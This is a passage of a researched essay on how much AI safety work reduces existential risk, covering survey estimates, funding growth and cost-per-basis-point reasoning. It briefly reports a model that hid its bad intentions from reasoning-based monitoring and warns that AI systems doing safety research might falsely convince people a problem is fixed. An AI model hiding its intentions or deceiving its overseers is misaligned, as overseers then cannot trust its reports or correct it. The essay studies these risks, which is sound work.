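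One respondent put the risk from too little research at 8% and the risk from misalignment at 10%. Another gave 25% and 30%, and a third gave 20% and 50%. By these answers, too little research accounts for 80%, 83% and 40% of the risk from misalignment. These shares are the reductions expected from an enormous increase in effort, so they must be spread over many doublings. If the increase were a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, each doubling would remove between about 5% and 16% of the remaining risk. If it were a millionfold, the range would be about 2.5% to 9%.

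Even this conversion overstates the effect of research. The respondent who answered 25% and 30% explained that a civilisation willing to pause everything for such a project would be willing to give up a lot of competitiveness, and that doing so would remove most of the danger. Such an answer makes it hard to separate the effect of more research from the effect of being able to wait for it.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk asked attendees whether their community should give more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 to +2. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), which covers 59 respondents, reports a mean of −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover and +0.78 for AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Only 15% chose technical safety research when asked to name up to three sub-fields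 that most needed significant extra resources.

Respondents who gave these answers may still have expected more alignment work to reduce risk substantially. One commenter thought some of them had assumed a fixed budget, so that favouring a neglected problem meant rating another one lower. A respondent could expect a doubling to remove 10% of the risk from misalignment and still prefer to spend the next dollar on something else. The organisers also acknowledge that the sample leans towards people who already consider these risks worth working on.

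Interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, asked experts which research direction would reduce existential risk the most. They also asked them to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to say what it had done. Answers to such questions can show how people expect safety work to succeed, but not how large they expect its effect to be.

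### How many doublings have there been?

Wiblin estimated that the world spent $3 million on AI safety in 2015 and $9 million in 2017, when fewer than 100 people worked directly on the problem. 80,000 Hours put 2020 spending at around $50 million in its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. Spending therefore doubled about four times in five years.

For headcount, the 2026 calculator cites a September 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff across 113 organisations. That is roughly three and a half doublings in eight years from Wiblin's figure of fewer than 100. The number of technical staff was growing by about 21% a year, which doubles it every 3.6 years and would have taken it past 700 by September 2026. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reported that the number of working researchers was growing by 25% a year, while applications to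 its fellowship grew by 80%.

Recent spending is harder to add up, partly because AI companies fund safety research internally. In a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens identified 77 organisations in the areas he covered but made no serious attempt to total their funding. He had the impression that technical research received much more than policy work. According to the review's summary, funding for getting safety policies adopted is less than 10% of funding for research. If Dickens is right that this work is neglected, the effect of the next doubling of the field depends heavily on which part grows.

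Suppose the risk was 10% in 2017 and staff then doubled three and a half times. If nothing else had changed, the risk would now be:

| Share of the remaining risk removed per doubling | Risk after 3.5 doublings |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7% |
| 5% | 8.4% |
| 7% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 6.9% |

The whole range of published figures produces a difference of less than three percentage points. 80,000 Hours' own estimates of the risk, however, rose from 1–10% in the profile of about 2017 to around 10% in 2022. It also said in 2022 that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. The rise doesn't show that safety work failed, because AI systems became far more capable over the same years and forecasters changed their minds about much else.

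Better forecasts would not remove this difficulty. A baseline estimate already allows for the safety work the forecaster expects, as Cotton-Barratt and his co-author told users of their 2015 tool. Someone who correctly predicted in 2017 that the field would grow elevenfold would have no reason to lower their risk estimate when that happened. Only unexpected growth should change the forecast, and unexpected growth may be a response to alarming news about AI.

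### What observation could show the effect?

Whether a catastrophe eventually happens would be almost no evidence about f. At a baseline risk of 10%, a doubling that removes 1% of the risk leaves a 90.1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while one that removes 10% leaves a 91% chance. Avoiding catastrophe would therefore be evidence for the higher figure by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1. We also can't observe what would have happened if the field had stayed small.

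Researchers can measure smaller effects directly, such as how much less often an AI system deceives its users after a change in training. To turn such a measurement into a value of f, they would need to know how much effort the improvement took and how closely the behaviour tracks the risk of catastrophe. The measured behaviour can be a very poor guide to that risk. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model continued to misbehave but hid its intentions better, so a measure based on its visible reasoning would have shown progress where there was none.

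Forecasters could at least state the number more carefully if an organiser asked each of them for two probabilities of catastrophe, one on the present course and one assuming that a specified kind of effort doubles from a specified date. The two answers would give both the share of risk removed and the percentage points removed, so nobody would have to choose between them in advance. The results would still be opinions, but readers could see how widely they differed and whether they changed after new results.

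### When AI systems do the research

All these figures are based on the assumption that doubling the field takes years of hiring and training. If AI systems could do the work of safety researchers, a developer with enough computing power could match the 2025 head count immediately by running 1,100 copies. About 1.1 million copies would amount to ten doublings, which would remove 40% of the risk if each doubling removed 5% of what remained, or 65% if each removed 10%.

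But copies of one system are likely to share blind spots, so they may all miss a mistake that independent researchers might catch. Some of the work may also have to happen in sequence. In 2017, Wiblin argued for starting early because the solution might require a series of insights that each depend on the last. Extra copies would speed up such a series only if they made each step faster.

The AI systems doing the research might also be misaligned. 80,000 Hours warns that advanced AI systems might convince people that a problem has been fixed when it hasn't. More work by such systems could then increase the risk. Attendees at the February 2026 summit disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a strategy or just a hope.

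The same systems could presumably also help developers build more capable AI, and Wiblin estimated that this work already received over 100 times as much money as safety work in 2017. If the risk depends on how far safety research has progressed by the time dangerous systems exist, a thousandfold increase in both kinds of work may reduce it much less than ten doublings of safety work alone.

Automation would also change the value of a human career in these models. In the 2026 calculator, a career adds 1.7 researcher-years to a total of 15,000. If AI systems raised that total to 15 million, the same career would contribute a thousandth as much to a doubling, and its estimated value would fall by the same factor. A person who helps direct or check the automated work could have much more influence than this estimate implies, but the calculator counts only hours of research and their quality,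 so an analyst would have to estimate that influence separately.

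## How far apart are the estimates of AI risk?

Estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of about ten thousand, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. Published figures for the share of that risk that a doubling would remove differ by a factor of ten.

### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The longest series of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first round, in which 352 respondents gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the same median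 for the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents. It also mentions a similar survey by Zhang and colleagues with a median of 2%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. That round also asked some respondents more directly how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Other respondents received one of two variants of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of either 5% or 10% for each of the three versions.

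AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Across all three variants of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

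The median doubled, which makes the change look larger than it was, since the mean rose by only about an eighth. Only just over half of respondents chose 10% or more, compared with between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a slightly less worried sample would have produced a lower median.

The choice between mean and median also matters for the tractability formula. If a doubling removes a fixed fraction f of the risk, the expected reduction is f times the mean of the analyst's probability distribution for r. An analyst who treats the spread of the 2023 answers as their own uncertainty should therefore use the mean, 16.2%, which makes safety work more than three times as valuable as it would be using the median, 5%.

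Neither average necessarily represents the field. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to the fourth round, and about 10% replied. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told *Scientific American* for its article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that he declined to take part in the 2023 round because many of the questions took the perspective of people who already fear an AI apocalypse. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the averages are too high.

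### Superforecasters and domain experts

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its first large tournament on existential risk, which compared the forecasts of domain experts with those of superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of human extinction from AI this century as near 3%, which was the domain experts' figure. The superforecasters' estimate was roughly an order of magnitude lower, according to Kauk, which would make it around 0.3%.

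In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel about a different outcome, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the median expert's probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

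Experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel agreed much more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters disagreed more about whether a disaster could grow to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier accidents to prompt governments to act.

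### Individuals and the AI safety community

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the best-known individual estimates, a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years.

Several researchers have recently given figures at least as high. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10% (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). That month, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable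 estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

Attendees at the February 2026 summit on existential risk, a group already inclined to take the danger seriously, gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

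*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who is sceptical of these dangers, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The list relies on other compilations and doesn't give the exact question or date for each estimate, so these figures are less reliable than the direct statements by Irving and Hubinger.

| Who gave the estimate | Date | Outcome | Period | Probability |
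|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Listed in 2025 | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters | Published 2023 | Extinction from AI | This century | Around 0.3% |
| Domain experts | Published 2023 | Extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2016 and 2022 | "Extremely bad" effect of high-level machine intelligence | Long run | Median 5% |
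| Machine-learning researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Machine-learning researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% |
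| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction from AI | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Existential risk summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies | Not stated | About 50% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Listed in 2025 | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | 99.9% |

The highest estimate is at least 9,990 times the lowest. Under proportional reduction, the value of the same safety work would differ by the same factor, depending on which estimate is used. Group medians differ much less, with the summit attendees' median of 25% about 80 times the superforecasters' 0.3%.

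### Different outcomes, periods and conditions

Part of this range exists because people were answering different questions. The AI Impacts question covers extinction and also a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems. The 2026 panel's question excludes that future unless the takeover also kills a tenth of humanity, but it does include a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild.

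*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that civilisation could collapse without humanity going extinct. People are widely scattered and don't all depend equally on modern infrastructure, so destroying global institutions wouldn't cause extinction unless something also killed all the survivors. An analyst who multiplies the panel's 10% by a scale factor equal to the value of humanity's entire future is treating every disaster that kills a tenth of the population as though it ended that future.

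Converting an estimate from one time period to another requires a further assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If the risk were the same in every decade, Hubinger's 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century, while Ord's 10% per century would be about 1% per decade. Few people expect the risk to be constant. In the rapid scenario, the median expert's estimate rises by four percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and by five over the following fifty years, so the annual risk roughly halves. Someone who expects AI systems to surpass humans soon, and most of the danger to come when they first do, could give nearly the same estimate for a decade as for a century.

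Some estimates also assume that AI will reach a certain level of ability. The 2016 and 2022 questions assumed that high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Someone certain of that could still put the overall risk at 50% if they thought governments had an even chance of preventing such systems from being built.

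The 2026 panel's two scenarios show how much such conditions can matter. Suppose two people accept its medians for 2100 and, for simplicity, treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If one thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and the other thinks it is 80% likely, their overall risk estimates are 3.6% and 8.4%. The estimates differ only because the two people disagree about the speed of AI progress, since they agree on how dangerous AI would be in each scenario.

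### How much safety work does an estimate include?

Most of these forecasters don't say how much safety work they expect, although the baseline r in the tractability formula should already allow for it.

Suppose cumulative safety research will double five times before dangerous systems exist, and each doubling removes 10% of the remaining risk. Two forecasters put the risk at 10%, but one means the risk after those five doublings and the other means the risk if all safety work stopped today.

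| What "10%" means | Risk if safety work stops today | Risk after the expected work | Cut from one doubling beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk after the expected work | 16.9% | 10% | 1.0 percentage points |
| Risk if safety work stops today | 10% | 5.9% | 0.59 percentage points |

An analyst who enters 10% as the baseline for both forecasters will overstate the value of extra work by about 70% for the second. The error is larger for people who think safety work is more effective. If each doubling removed only 1% of the risk, the second forecaster's baseline would be 9.5%, and the error would be small.

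Ord is unusual in saying whether his estimates account for humanity's response to the risks. He included the efforts he expected humanity to make as the danger became clearer, and wrote that his figures would otherwise have been substantially higher. He put existential risk from all causes at one in six, and compared the expected response to removing one of two bullets from a revolver before a game of Russian roulette. Without that response, the total would have been about one in three. If the response also halved the risk from AI, his 10% estimate would have been 20% without it.

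Researchers at MIT asked explicitly about mitigation, though for much smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* explains that the headline figure of 10% assumes no additional safeguards. According to IDM, the experts put 18 of the risks above 10%, but only five remained above that level when they assumed cost-effective mitigations. These answers don't show what share of the risk each doubling of work would remove, because the mitigations were not a doubling of any stated amount of work.

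The organisers of a public event at Harvard partly fixed the assumption by adding the word "unimpeded" to the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word as one possible reason the median was so far above the researchers' 5%, along with the self-selected audience and the progress in AI since 2023. To separate the effect of the wording from the other two, the organisers would have had to give each version of the question to a randomly chosen half of the audience.

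Any baseline, such as the 1% in the economist Charles Jones's model of safety spending, therefore needs a stated outcome, period and level of effort before it can be compared with another.

### Has the spread narrowed?

Repeated surveys don't show that the spread of estimates narrowed in 2025 or 2026. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that its questions have stayed almost identical since 2016, which makes the series the best available for comparisons over time. But its latest answers date from December 2024. Their median was higher than in 2023, and they still varied widely, with a quarter of respondents giving at least 25% and half giving less than 10%.

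The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figures don't settle the question either, because they concern a different outcome from the 3% and 0.3% in its earlier tournament and depend on how fast AI progresses.

Public statements suggest that people who were already worried have become more so. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) reports that many of them now expect the worst dangers within a few years, rather than in perhaps a decade as they once did, and that some former sceptics have partly changed their minds. The sceptics' shift would change the ratio between high and low estimates more. A sceptic who moves from 0.01% to 0.1% reduces that ratio tenfold, while a pessimist who moves from 50% to 100% only doubles it.

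Language models agree with one another much more closely than people do. Kauk asked 241 models the 2023 AI Impacts question in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released later. However, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written. If so, the models' answers add little independent evidence for the human estimates.

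## What changes if the reduction is fixed in percentage points?

The wide spread of risk estimates affects the value of safety work only if the work can reduce a higher risk by more percentage points. Under the absolute-reduction assumption, the reduction is the same whatever the initial risk, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree about what the work achieves.

The table shows what five people with different estimates of the baseline risk (0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%) should expect from the same programme of AI safety work in two cases: it removes 5% of the risk, or it removes 0.05 percentage points. The programme would double the resources going to the problem, and humanity will face the risk only once.

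| Baseline risk | Points removed, if the programme removes 5% of the risk | Risk left | Share removed, if the programme removes 0.05 points | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.095% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | 5% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 9.95% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 47.5% | 0.1% | 49.95% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 85.5% | about 0.06% | 89.95% |

The second column is the cut, which is 5% of the baseline in the first column, and the third column is the baseline minus the cut. The most pessimistic person expects a cut of 4.5 percentage points, 900 times the cut the most optimistic person expects, because their baseline of 90% is 900 times 0.1%.

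The last two columns assume absolute reduction. All five people now expect a cut of 0.05 points, and the fourth column shows this cut as a share of each person's baseline risk. The same 900-fold spread now appears in these shares, which range from half of the risk to about one part in 1,800. The shares can't fall below 0.05% because, as Thorstad points out, an absolute cut equals a proportional cut of the same size from a risk of 100%.

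A 5% proportional cut and a 0.05-point cut are equal at a baseline risk of 1%. An analyst who applied the same 5% to a baseline of 10% would instead fix the cut at 0.5 points, which is five times the lowest estimate of the risk. With a fixed cut, the reduction no longer depends on each person's baseline, but someone still has to choose the number of points.

### Disputes about the baseline

Suppose the programme costs $1 billion and a donor will pay up to $1 billion for each basis point of risk removed. Under proportional reduction, the programme costs $2 billion per basis point at a baseline of 0.1%, $200 million at 1%, $20 million at 10% and about $2.2 million at 90%. The donor should fund it only if the baseline is at least 0.2%, so people who disagree about the baseline may also disagree about the programme's priority.

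Under absolute reduction, the programme costs $200 million per basis point on all five estimates of the baseline risk, and the donor should fund it whichever estimate is right.

The choice between the two assumptions also affects which research is most useful to a donor. If reductions are proportional, narrowing the range of estimates of baseline risk could change where money should go. If they are absolute, a better forecast of baseline risk helps little, and the donor gains more from evidence about how many percentage points a particular kind of work removes.

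If a donor is unsure of the baseline risk, the mean of their estimates affects the expected reduction only under proportional reduction. A donor who thinks baselines of 0.1% and 50% are equally likely would expect a cut of about 1.25 percentage points under proportional reduction, compared with 0.05 points under absolute reduction.

The absolute assumption is hard to believe over many doublings. If every doubling removed another 0.05 percentage points, two doublings would eliminate a risk of 0.1%, but eliminating a risk of 90% would take 1,800. Removing 5% of the remaining risk each time would halve any baseline in about 14 doublings. A pessimist could reasonably expect the next doubling to remove only 0.05 points, perhaps because researchers lack a promising approach, without expecting every later doubling to remove so little.

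### When the baseline is too small

No programme can remove more risk than exists, so a fixed cut of c percentage points can lower a baseline risk of r by at most the smaller of c and r. In the example, the assumed cut is 0.05 percentage points, so this limit reduces the programme's value only when the baseline is below 0.05%. On an estimate of 0.01%, near the top of what Yann LeCun's published figure allows, eliminating the risk would remove only 0.01 percentage points, a fifth of the assumed cut.

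The donor in the example would still pay $1 billion for that one basis point and would refuse only at lower baselines. But the assumption of a fixed reduction becomes less plausible well before it becomes arithmetically impossible. At a baseline of 0.1%, the donor already has to believe that one doubling removes half of the risk.

The ceiling matters more for natural disasters than for most estimates of AI risk. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a question Linch posted on the EA Forum, illustrates this with Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the coming century. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at about one in a million, which is a hundredth of a basis point. If a donor values a reduction of one basis point at $1 billion, eliminating the asteroid risk is worth at most $10 million. Ord's estimate for climate change is about one in 1,000, or ten basis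 points, so eliminating that risk is worth at most $10 billion. On these figures, the donor can reject an asteroid project that costs more than $10 million without knowing how well it would work.

The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.3% chance of extinction from AI is 30 basis points, which is large enough to be cut by one or even five basis points. For people whose estimates are around this level or higher, the ceiling on the reduction isn't enough by itself to determine whether safety work is worth funding.

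### What people would pay for a basis point

Linch, who worked at Rethink Priorities, asked how many dollars effective altruists should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. People's answers and methods varied widely.

| Price of one basis point | How the respondent reached it |
|---|---|
| $25–50 million | Asked what sum they would be reluctant either to spend on a basis point or to take away from existing work to gain one |
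| $34–340 million | Worked backwards from an assumption that grants for the long-term future do 10–100 times as much good as global health grants |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Linch's range, worked backwards from a project that people had recently come to consider worth funding |
| $154 million | Estimated how much the risk would rise if effective altruism lost $2 billion |
| About $1 billion | Gut feeling |
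| $3.5 billion | Valued 700,000 present lives, which is 0.01% of 7 billion, at $5,000 each |
| $70–333 billion | Valued a stable future population, with a discount of 3–5% for each later year |

Linch was comfortable paying $100 million if the estimate of the reduction was robust, leaned slightly against paying $1 billion, and opposed paying much more than $10 billion. In 2022, Linch added that the $100 million to $1 billion range was off the cuff and that there were more reasons to raise it than to lower it.

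Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given a much higher figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Commenters explained that Cotra was referring to faster responses to new pathogens, and that the funder meant the figure as a conservative estimate of what extra money could achieve. The funder expected AI safety work to be more cost-effective.

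Nuño Sempere, who gave the last answer in the table, later argued in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that people had confused three questions: how much the lives at stake are worth, how much it would cost to do as much good through global health, and how cheaply money can reduce existential risk through a project. The third is the relevant question for someone choosing between such projects. Sempere compared this to buying headphones that bring $6,000 or more of benefit. Nobody should pay $6,000 for them if an excellent pair costs less than $500.

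Sempere proposed that reducing risk by a basis point for about $5.4 million should be an easy choice, while projects that cost more than about $3 billion per basis point should usually be rejected. The higher figure comes from imagining the largest effort humanity could plausibly organise, with 10–100 million people working for 5–50 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero.

The lower threshold is the price per basis point at which the existential risk community could eliminate all existential risk by spending all its money, so it depends on the baseline risk. With $10 billion available and a total risk of 20%, the community could afford $5 million for each of the 2,000 basis points. If the total risk were 2%, it could afford $50 million for each of the 200 basis points.

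When AI accounts for nearly all existential risk, a tenfold higher baseline lowers the threshold price per point to a tenth, because the community has ten times as many points to buy with the same money. If a programme's effect is proportional, it also removes ten times as many points, so the baseline cancels out. The programme then passes if the share of the risk it removes is at least as large as the share of the community's money it uses. If the programme's effect is absolute, it removes the same number of points at either baseline, so it looks *less* attractive to a pessimist. The dispute about priority described above arises when the price of a basis point is the same for everyone, as it is when a donor derives it from the value of the lives at stake.

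### A fund with a minimum cut

In *.01% Fund* (2022), Linch proposed a fund for projects that could reduce existential risk by more than 0.01 percentage points if all went well, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 points. The fund would have given each promising project between $30,000 and $10 million to get started, leaving larger funders to pay for expansion. Linch hoped that a numerical target would encourage applicants to be ambitious and to explain how their work would reduce the risk. But by September 2022, Linch had no real plans to launch the fund.

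The fund would have concentrated on areas other than AI. Linch thought a target in basis points was less useful in AI safety and governance, where people understood too little about which work would help. Linch also thought the risks outside AI were mostly too small for a target of 0.01 percentage points to discourage more ambitious projects. With that target, an AI safety researcher who had an uncertain chance of removing several points might aim too low.

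Two readers objected to treating basis points as interchangeable. One thought that $100 billion for 100 basis points, at $1 billion each, was more than effective altruism had and a bad use of money anyway. Linch replied that the first $10 billion might fund very good projects and the next billion much worse ones. Humanity might also be doomed or safe in many possible futures, whatever work is done. The other reader preferred to measure the percentage increase in the chance of survival, because the number of basis points a project removes from total risk depends on the other risks.

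The name of the fund caused some confusion too, and one reader had to ask whether "0.01%" meant 0.01 percentage points. It did.

### A government's cost-benefit test

The most detailed argument that uses an absolute risk reduction is Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which considers a package of measures that the United States could fund for a decade to reduce the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They claim that the package would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

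The listed costs total $319.6 billion. Most of this would pay for pandemic prevention, including $122.4 billion for a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Up to $10 billion, about 3% of the total, might go to AI safety and governance.

They calculate the benefit in four steps:

- With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe is at least 5/9. A 0.1-point cut in the risk of catastrophe therefore takes at least 0.055 points off each American's risk of death.
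- Across 330 million people, this saves an expected 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure used by the Department of Transportation, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Since the benefit may arrive only at the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the test even though this calculation excludes future generations and everyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits rise to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the costs.

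The package costs $400 billion for ten basis points, or $40 billion per basis point. With the larger cut, it costs $8 billion per basis point. Most people who answered Linch's question would have refused to pay this much. They were mainly considering what private donors could buy with limited money, whereas a government that values each citizen's life at $7 million can justify paying far more. The outcomes also differ, because humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people.

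Shulman and Thornley estimate the baseline by combining Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war. This gives a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. But they don't use this number in the four steps. They write that their risk estimates needn't be perfectly accurate and that it is often enough for the risks to "exceed some low value".

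They use a thought experiment rather than a calculation, asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours that differ in the ways we are uncertain about, in proportions that match the evidence. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar. They acknowledge that a full defence would take more space than they have.

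How effective the package must be to reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points depends on the baseline. At 1.85% per decade, a catastrophe occurs in 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds, and the package has to prevent one of these catastrophes, or about 5.4%. A sceptic who puts the risk ten times lower expects catastrophe in fewer than two in 1,000 worlds, so the package has to prevent more than half of them. The sceptic can accept every step of the cost-benefit calculation and still reject the 0.1-point reduction it assumes.

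Under proportional reduction, the package would remove about 5.4% of whatever baseline risk the reader believed in. On the cautious assumptions, its benefits would fall below $400 billion if that baseline were below about 1.15% per decade. Under absolute reduction, they would stay at $646 billion until the baseline fell below 0.1%. The package therefore looks much more robust to scepticism about the risk if its effect is fixed in percentage points, but only because this model assumes that the effect doesn't shrink as the baseline falls towards 0.1%.

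The result also doesn't show how much it costs to reduce AI risk. Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the reduction of 0.1 percentage points comes from AI work, and far more of the package's money would go to pandemics than to AI.

### Where absolute figures come from

Some authors multiply a baseline by a fraction and state the result in percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill do this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues that effects on the far future should dominate some of society's most important decisions. They cite estimates of the chance of an extinction-level pandemic this century that range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, depending on the method. They use 1 in 22,000 and assume that $250 billion spent on healthcare systems would remove 1% of this risk, an absolute reduction of about 1 in 2.2 million. If they had used the highest estimate, the absolute reduction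 would have been 1 in 5,000, and the same spending would have looked 440 times as effective.

Their AI estimate works the same way. They say that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial superintelligence at 1–10%, but they use a deliberately cautious baseline of 0.1%. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives the result as $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That chance is 1% of the 0.1% baseline, so the cost is $10 billion per basis point. If the baseline were 5% and the share were still 1%, the cost would be $200 million per basis point. A reader who saw only the 1-in-100,000 figure could mistake it for an estimate that holds at any baseline.

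The proportional assumption also appeared in the discussions of Linch's two posts. One respondent proposed valuing a project by multiplying the baseline risk, the fraction of it removed and the value of the lives at stake, and considered this more sensible than starting from a price for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. In the discussion of the fund, one example was a project that removed 5% of a risk of three percentage points, a reduction of 15 basis points. If the risk were 0.3 percentage points, removing 5% of it would be a reduction of only 1.5 basis points.

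Shulman and Thornley sometimes use fractions. To show that spending on pandemics is justified without forecasting unprecedented disasters, they consider pandemics as damaging as COVID-19, which have occurred about once a century. They think the package would easily reduce the annual risk of 1% by 20%, or 0.2 percentage points. A historical record supports this baseline, so readers have less room to disagree about it than about the baseline for AI.

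They use fractions again to show that interventions can undermine one another. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first chance, and a detection network halves the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25. Each measure halves whatever risk is left, so its absolute effect depends on how much remains.

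The respondent who arrived at $154 million started from a 10% risk over the next century and guessed what the risk would become if effective altruism lost various parts of an assumed $50 billion. The respondent did no explicit multiplication.

| Money lost | Risk | Money lost per basis point added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | $143 million |
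| $10 billion | 10.8% | $125 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $100 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | $71 million |

The prices in the last column fall because of diminishing returns, since the first money lost would be the least useful. But we can't tell from one person's guesses at a 10% baseline whether someone with a 1% baseline would expect losing $2 billion to add 0.13 percentage points or 0.013.

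Sempere estimated the AI safety community's effect directly, as a reduction in existential risk of 0.01 to 2 percentage points. After accounting for the community's size, costs and career lengths, Sempere put the cost at $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. Sempere started with the whole community because a single researcher's effect is too small to grasp intuitively. The model has no separate baseline risk, and Sempere doesn't say whether a higher baseline would have led to a larger range.

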